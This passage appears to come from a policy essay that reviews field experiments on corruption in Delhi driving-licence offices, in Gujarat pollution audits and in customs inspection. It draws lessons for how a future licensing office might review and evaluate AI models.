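| Got a permanent licence | 37% | 65% | 45% |
| *Among those who got one:* | | | |
| Days from learner's to permanent licence | 48 | 30 | 53 |
| Used an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| Took the official road test | 30% | 36% | 51% |
| Total spending, in rupees | 1,127 | 1,143 | 947 |
| Could not drive | 61% | 69% | 11% |

The offices responded strongly to how much applicants wanted a licence. The bonus raised the share who got one by 28 percentage points and cut the wait by 18 days. The extra licence holders had not earned their licences by practising. In the bonus group, 77% of licence holders said nobody had ever taught them to drive, against 49% in the comparison group.

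Being able to drive helped much less. The lessons cut the share who could not drive from 61% to 11%, but they raised the share who got a licence by only 8 points. Among those who had tried for a licence, the increase was 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Multiplying the first and last rows of the table gives a rough estimate of how many men got a licence without knowing how to drive: about 45 of every 100 in the bonus group, compared with 23 in the comparison group and 5 in the lesson group.

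*Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the same team's 2007 version, reaches the same conclusions with slightly different figures. *obtaining drivers license in india*, a reader's 2008 summary on the blog Economics for India, reports that close to 71% of all licence holders skipped the test.

Bertrand and colleagues lost track of more people in the comparison and lesson groups than in the bonus group, perhaps because those people had less money to collect. Some may have got licences without reporting it. The researchers therefore recalculated the results assuming that the missing members of those two groups got licences at the bonus group's rate of 65%. The recalculated rates were 54% in the lesson group and 45% in the comparison group, still below the bonus group's rate.

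### How officials used the test

Only seven participants, 2% of those who got a licence, reported bribing an official directly. The rest of the unofficial money went to agents, private fixers who guide an applicant through the office for a fee. Agents are illegal in India but easy to find. They approached 86% of the participants who eventually got a licence. When one of the researchers asked a rickshaw driver in another Indian city to take her to the place for driving licences, he drove her to an agent.

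In the comparison group, 94% of licence holders who didn't hire an agent had taken the road test at least once, compared with 12% of those who did. The agents' clients spent about 720 rupees more and were 38 percentage points more likely to fail the surprise test. These two differences don't come from random assignment, because participants chose whether to hire an agent, and bad drivers had the most reason to. The lesson group is more informative. Nearly nine in ten of its licence holders could drive, yet 59% of them paid an agent.

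They paid because driving well did not help them pass the official test. Among participants who had started without an agent and taken that test, Bertrand and colleagues counted those who got their licence on the first attempt, with no retest and no agent. The rate was 65% in the comparison group, 67% in the bonus group and 68% in the lesson group. When the researchers divided the participants by their results on the surprise test instead, 74% of those who could not drive had succeeded on the first attempt, against 65% of those who could. These participants were a self-selected minority, so the nine-point gap may mean nothing, but there is no sign that good drivers did better. In the earlier formula for a licensing office's errors, the Delhi test had an *a* (unsafe applicants passed) of about 0.74 and an *s* (safe ones blocked) of about 0.35, which is no better than drawing lots.

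A third of applicants therefore failed for no good reason, which set each of them back a week and meant another trip to the office. Many then gave up on the official route. Among lesson-group members who switched to an agent partway through, 42% said they did so after failing a test, compared with 13% of switchers in the comparison group. The agent took the fee and the client got a licence without a test. The researchers later sent actors to agents, and in 81% of the conversations the agent said they would handle all the bribes to officials. Nobody saw the money change hands, so it is an inference, though a strong one, that officials received a share.

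Agents charged about the same fee whether they were extorting it from good drivers, who paid to avoid being failed unfairly, or colluding with bad drivers who deserved to fail.

An individual examiner gains little by failing people at random, since the applicant may hire an agent who works with a different examiner, but examiners gain as a group because every arbitrary failure sends more customers to the agents. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that the officials were cooperating in some way, or at least looking after one another.

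### Why the fee was not speed money

Some economists and political scientists have defended bribery as a way round pointless delay. They argue that when an office is slow, the applicants in the greatest hurry pay to go first, and the public loses nothing because everyone in the queue was entitled to the permit. Part of the Delhi evidence fits this defence, since people who wanted a licence quickly did get it quickly.

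Saved time explains only a small part of what people paid to use an agent. An agent saved about two hours at the office, which was worth about 80 rupees to a typical participant earning about 40 rupees an hour. People paid roughly 600 rupees, and the other 520 mainly bought freedom from the road test. Bertrand and colleagues put the cost of learning to drive at about 1,800 rupees, made up of 1,000 for lessons and 800 for the learner's time. An applicant who cared only about the licence would therefore save 1,200 rupees by hiring an agent and never learning to drive.

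The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2006) gives a reason why the officials would not rely on slowness alone. Hiring someone to stand in line costs very little in India, so a long queue can't push the bribe up very far. Failing applicants arbitrarily can push it up further, because hiring a stand-in doesn't help them avoid being failed.

Laziness would also have produced a different pattern. Testing a driver takes more work than passing him without a test, yet examiners did test the applicants who came without agents. An examiner who is already in the car can easily notice that the driver doesn't know how to use the clutch.

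Bribes in Delhi let applicants skip the driving test, the one step that protected other people on the road. A bribe that only sped up the queue would not have changed what the licence meant. Economics for India concluded that the agents' trade led to more bad drivers and therefore more accidents, but the experiment did not measure accidents. Some participants may have learned to drive after getting the licence, for their own safety, but they no longer had to do so to get one.

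### What agents could not arrange

After the main experiment, the researchers sent six trained actors to 224 agents. The actors were college-age men of similar height, weight and dress, so that any difference in the agents' answers would come from the request and not from the man making it. Each used one of six scripts. One described an applicant who could drive and had all his papers, and the others each added one problem.

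| The actor's problem | Agents who said they could get the licence | Average final price, in rupees |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | 1,278 |
| Cannot drive and has no time to learn | 100% | 1,341 |
| No proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| No proof of residence | 50% | 2,563 |
| Needs it in less than the legal 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| Cannot come back to the office | 5% | 1,595 |

Inability to drive was the only problem that every agent could get around, and it added almost nothing to the price. Some agents wouldn't help an applicant who lacked proof of address, and the others charged double. Since the licence is meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road, inability to drive should have been the harder problem to get around.

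Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what a superior could check afterwards. A superior can see from the file whether the proof of address is missing, and the dates on the two licences show whether 30 days passed. But nobody reading the file can tell how the applicant drove, or whether he drove at all. In the earlier formula for when a corrupt deal pays, the chance of detection *p* is therefore close to zero for a skipped road test and noticeably higher for a missing document.

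The experiment did not test this interpretation directly. The last row has a simpler explanation, which is that the applicant had to come to the office to be photographed. Records also did not stop every agent, since half would supply a licence without proof of residence and four-fifths would do so without proof of age. A record makes a deal riskier only if someone outside the deal might read it, and in Delhi even the honest readers were badly equipped. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) found in its *Report on Government of NCT of Delhi* (2005) that the transport department had spent 7.25 million rupees trying to connect its headquarters with the district offices by computer, without success.

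### Raids, driving schools and automated tracks

Policing the agents has had little lasting effect where demand for them remained. In 2014 anti-corruption officers raided a transport office in the Hyderabad area and seized 128,000 rupees from 32 agents. The Hans India (2014) reported that agents were outside the office again five days later, looking for customers. In Delhi, years after the experiment, The Sunday Guardian found driving schools that quoted 2,500 and 3,000 rupees for a licence and said the customer need not appear for a test.

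Another idea was to let driving schools certify their own pupils, so that officials could no longer charge for a pass. Open Magazine thought this appealing in theory but doubted that India had a workable alternative to its corrupt systems. The schools' incentives give some reason for doubt, because the schools in the Sunday Guardian's report were already selling licences without tests.

The more ambitious remedy is to record and score the driving test automatically. On an automated track, cameras and sensors follow the car through a set course and a computer scores the result, so the examiner has much less discretion. A few cities, including Bengaluru, had such systems before Delhi did. According to The Better India's *Applying for a Driver's Licence?*, the Delhi government planned tracks near most of its transport offices by the middle of 2018, at 10 million rupees each, with cameras around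 the course and on the dashboard. National policy has moved in the same direction. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Revised scheme guidelines*, which followed a 2019 change in the law, call for licences based on "an objective scientific process of testing skills" and cite a report that attributed 82% of road accidents to drivers.

Automated test tracks were still spreading in 2026. In September a centre with cameras and sensors was testing drivers in Prayagraj, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. The inspector in charge said that some applicants were putting off the test because they were afraid of failing, and that he had been telling them they would get no licence without it, according to Hindustan Times' *Driving tests go hi-tech with automated centre in Prayagraj* (2026). Few applicants in Delhi had needed to worry about the test in 2004. In nearby Varanasi the carmaker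 Maruti runs the test under camera surveillance and applicants receive the result by phone, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਡਰਾਈਵਿੰਗ ਲਾਇਸੈਂਸ ਟੈਸਟ ਹੋਇਆ ਹੋਰ ਸਖ਼ਤ* (2026). Maruti sells more cars when more people can drive, but it gains almost nothing from passing any one applicant. Researchers at the National Institute of Technology in Calicut want AI to judge how safely a person drives as well as how well they steer, but their tool is still on trial, according to Firoz's *One wrong move, and AI spots it*.

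Cameras and sensors are not in themselves evidence of safer roads, and a change in the pass rate would not settle the question. A lower pass rate could mean either that the track is catching bad drivers or that someone is failing good ones to drum up business, which is how a third of the applicants came to fail in the experiment. Retesting people who have just passed or failed would be more informative, because it would show whether the official result predicts the second one. Crash records would also help, but they take years to build up, and roads, traffic and policing change in the meantime.

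Automation also leaves agents some ways to sell a pass. An agent could send a better driver in the client's place, or pay whoever copies the score into the licence database. These frauds are harder than skipping the test because someone has to falsify a record that already exists. Free Press Journal's *Driving Licence Test Bar Raised To 75%* reported that in 2026 the transport ministry proposed raising the pass mark in the assessment after its safe-driving tutorial from 60% to 75%. A higher pass mark does nothing to prevent these frauds, since it affects only people who take the assessment honestly.

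### Many drivers, few developers

The Delhi offices issued more than 300,000 licences in a year, to people who earned a few thousand rupees a month. Frontier AI developers are few and very rich, so corruption would probably take a different form. The agents in Delhi charged nearly everyone the same, because they were selling a routine service to strangers. An official with three applicants a year could study each one and tailor the bribe. He would hardly need agents to bring him customers, although paid intermediaries do handle AI filings in China. A large developer can also defend itself in ways that a young man in Delhi could not, such as hiring lawyers, complaining to a minister, or releasing its model in another country first.

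An arbitrary AI regulator would also be harder to expose because it would decide few cases. Bertrand and colleagues could show that the driving test ignored skill because they had hundreds of applicants to compare. If an AI office approves four models and refuses two, nobody can tell from statistics whether it assessed them or guessed.

The point about records applies better to AI. An AI licensing office can easily verify that a developer filed on time and attached a safety report. It is much harder to tell from the file whether anyone tested the model properly and whether the result justified approval, so those are the parts of the review that a corrupt office is most likely to sell. But an AI review is easier to repeat than a driving test, because a driver may improve or get worse between tests, while a stored copy of a model's weights stays the same. If the office has to keep that copy,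 along with the test questions and the model's full answers, an independent tester can repeat the review months later on the same model that the office approved.

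## Pollution auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, used to choose and pay the auditors who reported on their pollution. In 2009 the state's environmental regulator let a team of economists take that choice away from about half of the eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, and send engineers to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same economists also tested extra visits by government inspectors, and some later helped the regulator build a market that relied on automatic monitors.

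### Auditors on the factory's payroll

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court thought official inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent their findings to the plant and the board.

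The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to give up a client after three years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor, so in Tirole's three-tier model the agent was paying the supervisor.

The low price of audits suggested that many were not done properly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), and people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought them unreliable. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

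To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers unannounced to a sample of plants under the old system to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were below the limit, with 73% of plants in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

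The auditors' readings could have clustered below the limit without fraud. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, and they didn't. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a safe number was cheaper for the auditors than taking a sample.

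### The new rules for auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and the researchers chose 233 at random for the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not the dates.

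In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which measures how widely those readings varied. They then averaged the results into one score per auditor. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had understated pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because overstatements could cancel understatements, a careless auditor might score well, but one who always understated pollution would not.

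Near the end of the second year, engineers rechecked plants under both systems. The table shows the shares for all pollutants combined, calculated from the published estimates.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Within the legal limit* | | | |
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| *Between 75% and 100% of the limit* | | | |
| Old system | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
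| New system | 18% | 9% | 9 points |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest auditors. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial reason to.

### How the plants responded

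About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants in the new system had reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants without separating the two. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

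The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest, and most still exceeded the limit afterwards.

The board's enforcement pattern explains this. After its own inspections, the board warned of closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest report was therefore likely to bring serious penalties only for the worst polluters. The researchers estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

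### Which parts of the package mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed.

When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is some evidence that the pay had an effect, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else might have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant in the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

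A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have to spend about 26,000 more to take real ones. Inventing readings was therefore still the most profitable choice, and only the possibility of a back-check made it risky. Back-checks without random assignment would also have been weak, because auditors known for leniency would still have attracted customers.

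In the earlier formula for when a corrupt deal is profitable, the auditor's possible loss *L* had always been large, because he could lose his certification, but the chance of detection *p* had been close to zero. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of at least one back-check. One mismatch might be innocent, since pollution changes from week to week, but several in the same direction are hard to explain away.

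### Inspectors who chose whom to visit

During the audit trial, the researchers also tried a simpler remedy at some of the same plants, doubling the rate of government inspections and requiring the board to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants assigned extra visits complied only slightly more than the others, even though, according to the study's working-paper version, they were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation.

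The researchers suspected that the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants. To find out, they built a mathematical model of the dealings between the board and the plants, using the results of the experiment and records of about 10,000 interactions. In the model, the costs of regulation fell mostly on extremely dirty plants. The 2014 version estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra random visits as under normal practice, because a random visit was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

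When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the model to simulate inspections, and found that those assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned by lottery. This estimate depends on the model being right. The experiment itself showed only that many additional random visits achieved little.

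Officials evidently knew something about which plants were dirty, and choosing plants by lottery made no use of that knowledge. This is evidence against removing discretion everywhere. The audit reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, because plants wanted lenient ones. Inspectors, however, seem to have used their discretion over which plants to visit to look for the worst offenders.

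The value of that discretion depends on the officials' motives. In the year before the trial, the board cut off utilities at least once at about a tenth of the sampled plants, so it was willing to hurt firms. A more corrupt office might visit the plants that had not paid bribes. A regulator could guard against this by choosing a minority of visits at random and leaving the rest to its officials' judgment. If the random visits kept turning up badly polluting plants that officials had never visited, someone should investigate why the officials had skipped them.

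Even the Gujarat officials had poor information. The 2018 study also found that better monitoring would cut pollution, and the board's next experiment used machines to do the monitoring.

### Continuous monitors and the emissions market

The board required 318 large coal-burning plants around the city of Surat to install continuous emissions monitors, which measure the particulate matter leaving a chimney and transmit the readings. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that an earlier randomised trial had found that the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. The law allowed officials to penalise a plant only based on samples taken in person, so a high reading from a monitor could not by itself lead to a penalty.

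In 2019 the board moved 162 of the plants, chosen at random, into a market that put a price on their emissions readings. It capped the total weight of particulates the plants could emit in each period of four to six weeks and issued permits for one kilogram each. The board gave plants 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest. Cleaner plants could sell their spare permits to dirtier ones.

Each plant also paid a deposit in advance. If it ended a period without enough permits, the board deducted 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short, twice the highest price at which permits could trade. In the first period, one plant was 3,260 kilograms short and had not posted its deposit. The board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

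Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases, whereas only 66% of them had met the old limits before the market began. These figures measure compliance with different rules, so comparing emissions is more useful. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that trading cut the cost of achieving any given level of emissions by 11%.

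Part of the fall in emissions came from a stricter cap, which the board lowered from 280 to 170 tons a month after seeing how cheaply plants could comply. The market also introduced trading, a limit on total weight and fines set by formula together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even so, monitors that had achieved nothing on their own became part of a working system once their readings led to predictable fines.

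Monitors sometimes stopped transmitting, which could benefit a heavily polluting plant. The market's designers filled each gap with an assumed level of emissions, which rose with the share of missing data. This gave plants a reason to keep their monitors transmitting, but it did not prevent a monitor from reading too low, and plants helped calibrate their own devices.

Officials also regained some discretion. When the market reopened after the 2020 lockdown, 37 plants would have broken the rules because their assumed emissions were high. Many plants were still closed and petitioned the board, which gave them extra permits. That decision seems fair, but it means officials could waive even automatic fines, and officials in another office might sell such waivers.

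The board has since started a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### The audit reform after the trial

In January 2015 the Gujarat board adopted a revised audit scheme that cited the experiment. The board would assign auditors at random, pay them a set fee and have academic experts recheck their work, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial. 3ie's list of the scheme's features does not include pay for accuracy. According to J-PAL, two months later the board introduced software that draws the auditor for each plant, so that neither officials nor auditors choose.

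gulzar05 (2015), an Indian commentator's blog, doubted that anyone had needed a long and expensive trial to learn that auditors do better work when the firm does not select and pay them. The blog pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. It conceded that the trial helped the reformers overcome resistance inside the board. The trial also measured how false the old reports were and showed that the worst polluters responded to honest ones, neither of which was obvious beforehand.

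The scheme's later record is less impressive. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined 26 reports from large plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. It found that only six gave the total weight of pollution emitted, and that five of those six had calculated it wrongly. The pollution auditors' readings did not match the board's inspection reports or the continuous monitors. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the reports. The chapter concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

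Readings taken on different days can differ without fraud, so the mismatches do not prove it. These plants were also much larger than the ones in the experiment. A back-check helps only if somebody follows up the discrepancies, and the board was losing the staff to do so. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the number of permits the board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter, so samples per permit fell from about two to fewer than one.

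Other governments have copied parts of the design. In Odisha, in eastern India, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to choose auditors at random and pay them itself, while plants paid the board a flat yearly fee. In return, the board exempted these plants, which were in a class below the most polluting, from its routine inspections. The exemption saves staff time, but it also gives up the kind of inspection that officials in Gujarat had targeted effectively at the worst polluters.

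India made auditing national policy in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of auditors, but they leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines and do not mention repeat measurements. The rules also include audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that experts think the system depends on the auditors' independence, and that pollution boards have limited capacity to punish offenders. By June 2026 the environment minister was also presenting the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

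When an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students published by Law and Other Things, objects that this makes the audit merely advisory. The arrangement also creates an opening for corruption, because a plant with an honest auditor can still bribe the official. The critique notes that an official who overrides an auditor must give written reasons and get a senior civil servant's approval. But the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may never learn that an auditor's finding was overruled.

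### What AI evaluators would need

The Gujarat reform could be a model for the private evaluators who might test AI systems for a licensing office, but only if the tests are repeatable. Back-checks worked because the engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, with the same methods and against the same limits. An AI office would have to standardize the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring. It would also need to know how much honestly reported results vary between runs before it accused an evaluator of lying.

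The results of some AI tests depend on the tester's skill, such as trying to talk a model into helping with a weapon. One honest evaluator might fail where another succeeds. A regulator that treated every such difference in results as fraud would punish evaluators for being less skilled than the person who checked them.

The office would also need enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and a separate group of engineering colleges to check them. If a country has only three competent AI evaluators, a developer can cultivate all three before one is randomly assigned, and the evaluators may be reluctant to expose one another. Duflo and colleagues warned that even in Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. They also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator probably would. That conflicts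 with Tirole's advice to keep such relationships short.

A 20% sample would be too small for so few models. An evaluator who falsifies one report a year would escape a back-check four times out of five, and no pattern of false reports would emerge. With only a handful of models to license, the office could repeat the most important tests on every one.

Finally, developers must not pay their evaluators directly. They could instead pay a levy into a common fund, which could pay evaluators a fee that covers the full cost of the tests and does not depend on the result. This offers less protection if an evaluator earns most of its income from other work for the same developers. India's 2025 rules address that problem by barring auditors from checking projects to which they have sold other services.

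The body that holds the fund must also spend it. Gujarat's government took almost five years to set up a scheme for using the guarantees polluters had forfeited, and the pollution board still held 487 million rupees of this money at the end of 2020. An AI evaluator who had to wait that long for the state to pay would look to developers for income.

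## Customs inspection by private firms and by algorithm

Gujarat kept its pollution officials and changed who chose and paid the auditors. Other governments trusted their customs officers even less. From 1985, dozens of these governments hired foreign companies to value imports before the goods left the exporting country. Later, many customs agencies used software to assign shipments to officers. Both reforms raised tax revenue at first, but each left some decisions open, and importers or officials used those decisions to get around the reform.

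A customs officer decides how much duty an importer owes on a shipment, usually a percentage of its value. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Outsourcing Customs Inspections* (2015) gives the example of an officer who records 10,000 computers worth $3,000 each as 100 computers worth $500 each. The taxable value falls from $30 million to $50,000, and the officer and the importer can share the duty saved. Besides colluding with importers, officers can extort money from them by holding up correctly declared shipments until they pay.

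### Hiring foreign inspectors

Under pre-shipment inspection, the importer tells an inspection firm that a shipment is coming. The firm's agents in the exporting country examine the goods at the factory or port and send the importing government a report of their type, quantity and value. They often seal the container as well. Local customs officers still collect the duty, but their superiors can compare what the importer paid with what the report implies he owed. The report raises the chance of detection, *p*, in the earlier formula for when a corrupt deal pays.

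The Geneva firm SGS started the first programme for Indonesia in 1985. Fifty countries had tried one by the end of 2000, nearly all with one of four European firms. The firms typically charged about 1% of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250 a shipment, and together earned roughly $500 million a year.

In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) tested whether governments got their money's worth from private customs inspectors. He used data on 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000, including 19 with data from both before and after they hired inspectors. Poorer and more corrupt countries were more likely to hire them, so simply comparing countries with and without inspection would be misleading. Yang instead compared each country's import duty revenue with its own earlier trend. Revenue rose by 15% to 30% in the first five years of inspection, while other taxes hardly changed,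 so a general improvement in the economy or the tax office is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when he looked only at periods when the national leader, the finance minister and the head of customs all stayed in their posts.

On Yang's most cautious estimate, a country with $100 million of imports paid the inspectors $0.9 million a year and collected an extra $2.3 million in duty. Duties rose further after year five, but other taxes also rose a few years later, so Yang thought other reforms might be responsible. He also compared the imports each country recorded with the exports its trading partners reported sending there. The recorded share improved by about 7% in the first five years, and then the improvement disappeared.

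An average can also hide failures in individual countries. Anson's *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* found that under-declaration of values increased in Argentina and Indonesia after inspection began. A government that hires inspectors to please its foreign lenders may never compare the inspectors' reports with the duty collected, and a corrupt senior official does not want to make that comparison.

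### The Philippine threshold

The Philippines hired inspectors in 1987. In late 1989 the inspection programme covered goods from nine Asian countries but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers then split large shipments into small ones or declared values just under the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, tracked how importers responded to the lower limits, using goods from all other countries as a comparison.

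| Share of imports by value | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| *From the nine inspected countries* | | |
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| *From all other countries* | | |
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones let licensed manufacturers import materials duty-free. The government had also exempted shipments to the zones from inspection, and people in the trade told Yang that some goods bound for the zones ended up in ordinary shops. Small shipments became less common, as the government had intended, but imports through the zones rose by more than small shipments fell. Yang could not rule out that duty avoidance as a whole had stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could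 move into a zone and qualify for the exemption. But importers shifted more when tariffs were higher, so they were avoiding the duty and not just the nuisance of inspection.

In Yang's model, a crackdown can make evasion worse. Suppose an importer owes duty of *D* and hides a fraction *s* of it. This costs him *cs*², which grows with the fraction hidden, plus a fixed cost *F* to set up the scheme. He gains most by hiding a fraction *D*/2*c*, which earns him *D*²/4*c* − *F*.

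In an invented example, an importer owes $100,000 in duty. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a *c* of $100,000, so he would hide half the duty and gain $25,000. Using a zone has a *c* of only $60,000 but costs $20,000 to set up, so he would gain about $21,700. He therefore splits his shipments. If a lower threshold raises the *c* of splitting to $150,000, his gain from it falls to about $16,700. He then moves to the zone, and his evasion rises from 50% of the duty to 83%. An importer who owes only $40,000 can't recover the cost of setting up in a zone, so he keeps splitting shipments, and the lower threshold cuts his evasion from 20% of the duty to 13%.

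The government also lost money on the inspections themselves. It paid at least $225 for each one, but a $500 shipment owed only $89 in duty at the average tariff of 17.8%. Yang estimates that over 15 months the lower threshold brought the treasury $24.6 million and cost it $61.4 million, more than half of which was duty lost through the zones.

Yang's two studies are compatible, because the Philippine programme covered less than half of imports at the time, while programmes elsewhere usually covered 80% to 90%. But Colombia had the same problem. When it inspected only some types of goods, imports of the exempt types rose sharply, according to Global Anticorruption Blog.

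Inspection took the valuation of goods away from customs officers, but it made control over which goods to inspect more valuable. An official who sets a threshold or grants an exemption can let through more untaxed goods than any officer on the dock. An AI licence needs similar rules about which models it covers. A developer might divide a project to stay under a size limit, or choose a kind of release the law exempts, such as the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that the American review of 2026 left out. The largest developers, whom a licence is mainly meant to control, can best afford the fixed cost of rearranging their business in this way.

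### Why governments ended the contracts

Advocates of private inspection relied on the firms' reputations. Global Anticorruption Blog argued that a few large firms did this work and that steady business was worth more to them than any single corrupt deal. That is a good reason to expect honest valuations, but a firm that values every container correctly can still win its contract by bribing the minister who awards it.

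Some critics feared that hired inspectors would weaken the customs service, since a government that can buy honest valuations has less reason to train its own staff. According to the blog's reply, a government could hire inspectors and train its own staff, and a small, poor country might reasonably outsource for a long time.

Trade negotiators did the most to end the practice. In 2013 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to stop requiring pre-shipment inspection for classifying and valuing goods, and the agreement took effect in 2017. *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections* (Beverelli, Braml and colleagues, 2022) reports that the value of imports subject to inspection fell from $700 billion in 2010 to $87 billion in 2018. It estimates that an inspection requirement cut trade in the affected goods by 4.9% on average, because it added cost and delay.

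The loss came entirely from varied manufactured products such as machinery. For food, inspection increased trade by about 14%, and trade more than doubled where the importing country also demanded proof that goods met its health rules. Beverelli and colleagues explain that buyers learn from an inspection that a product is safe, which they can't easily check themselves. The 2013 agreement did not forbid safety inspections. An AI licence would be more like a safety inspection than a cargo valuation, so the case for hiring outside testers is stronger than the collapse of these contracts suggests.

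### Assigning inspectors by computer

More than 100 customs agencies process import declarations with the same United Nations software, which by default assigns each declaration to an inspector at random, allowing for workload. An importer who doesn't know which inspector he will get can't easily arrange a bribe in advance. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether random assignment worked in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

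About 16 inspectors worked there each year, and each oversaw the collection of about $17 million, or 1.3% of the country's tax revenue. They earned around $11,000 a year, 21 times the national income per head, and kept 5% to 20% of the fines they imposed. High pay and a share of the fines are standard remedies for corruption, but in the researchers' 2017 survey of the country's inspectors, only 23% thought their colleagues acted with integrity and only 6% thought anyone punished unethical conduct.

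Importers deal with inspectors only through a licensed customs broker, who files the declaration online. GasyNet, a private company that works for the customs service, then scores the risk of fraud, and the software sends the declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest waiting. The inspector accepts or corrects the declared value, and the broker pays the tax. The port manager can move a declaration to another inspector, for example when someone is ill, and did so for 6% of declarations.

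### Testing for manipulated assignment

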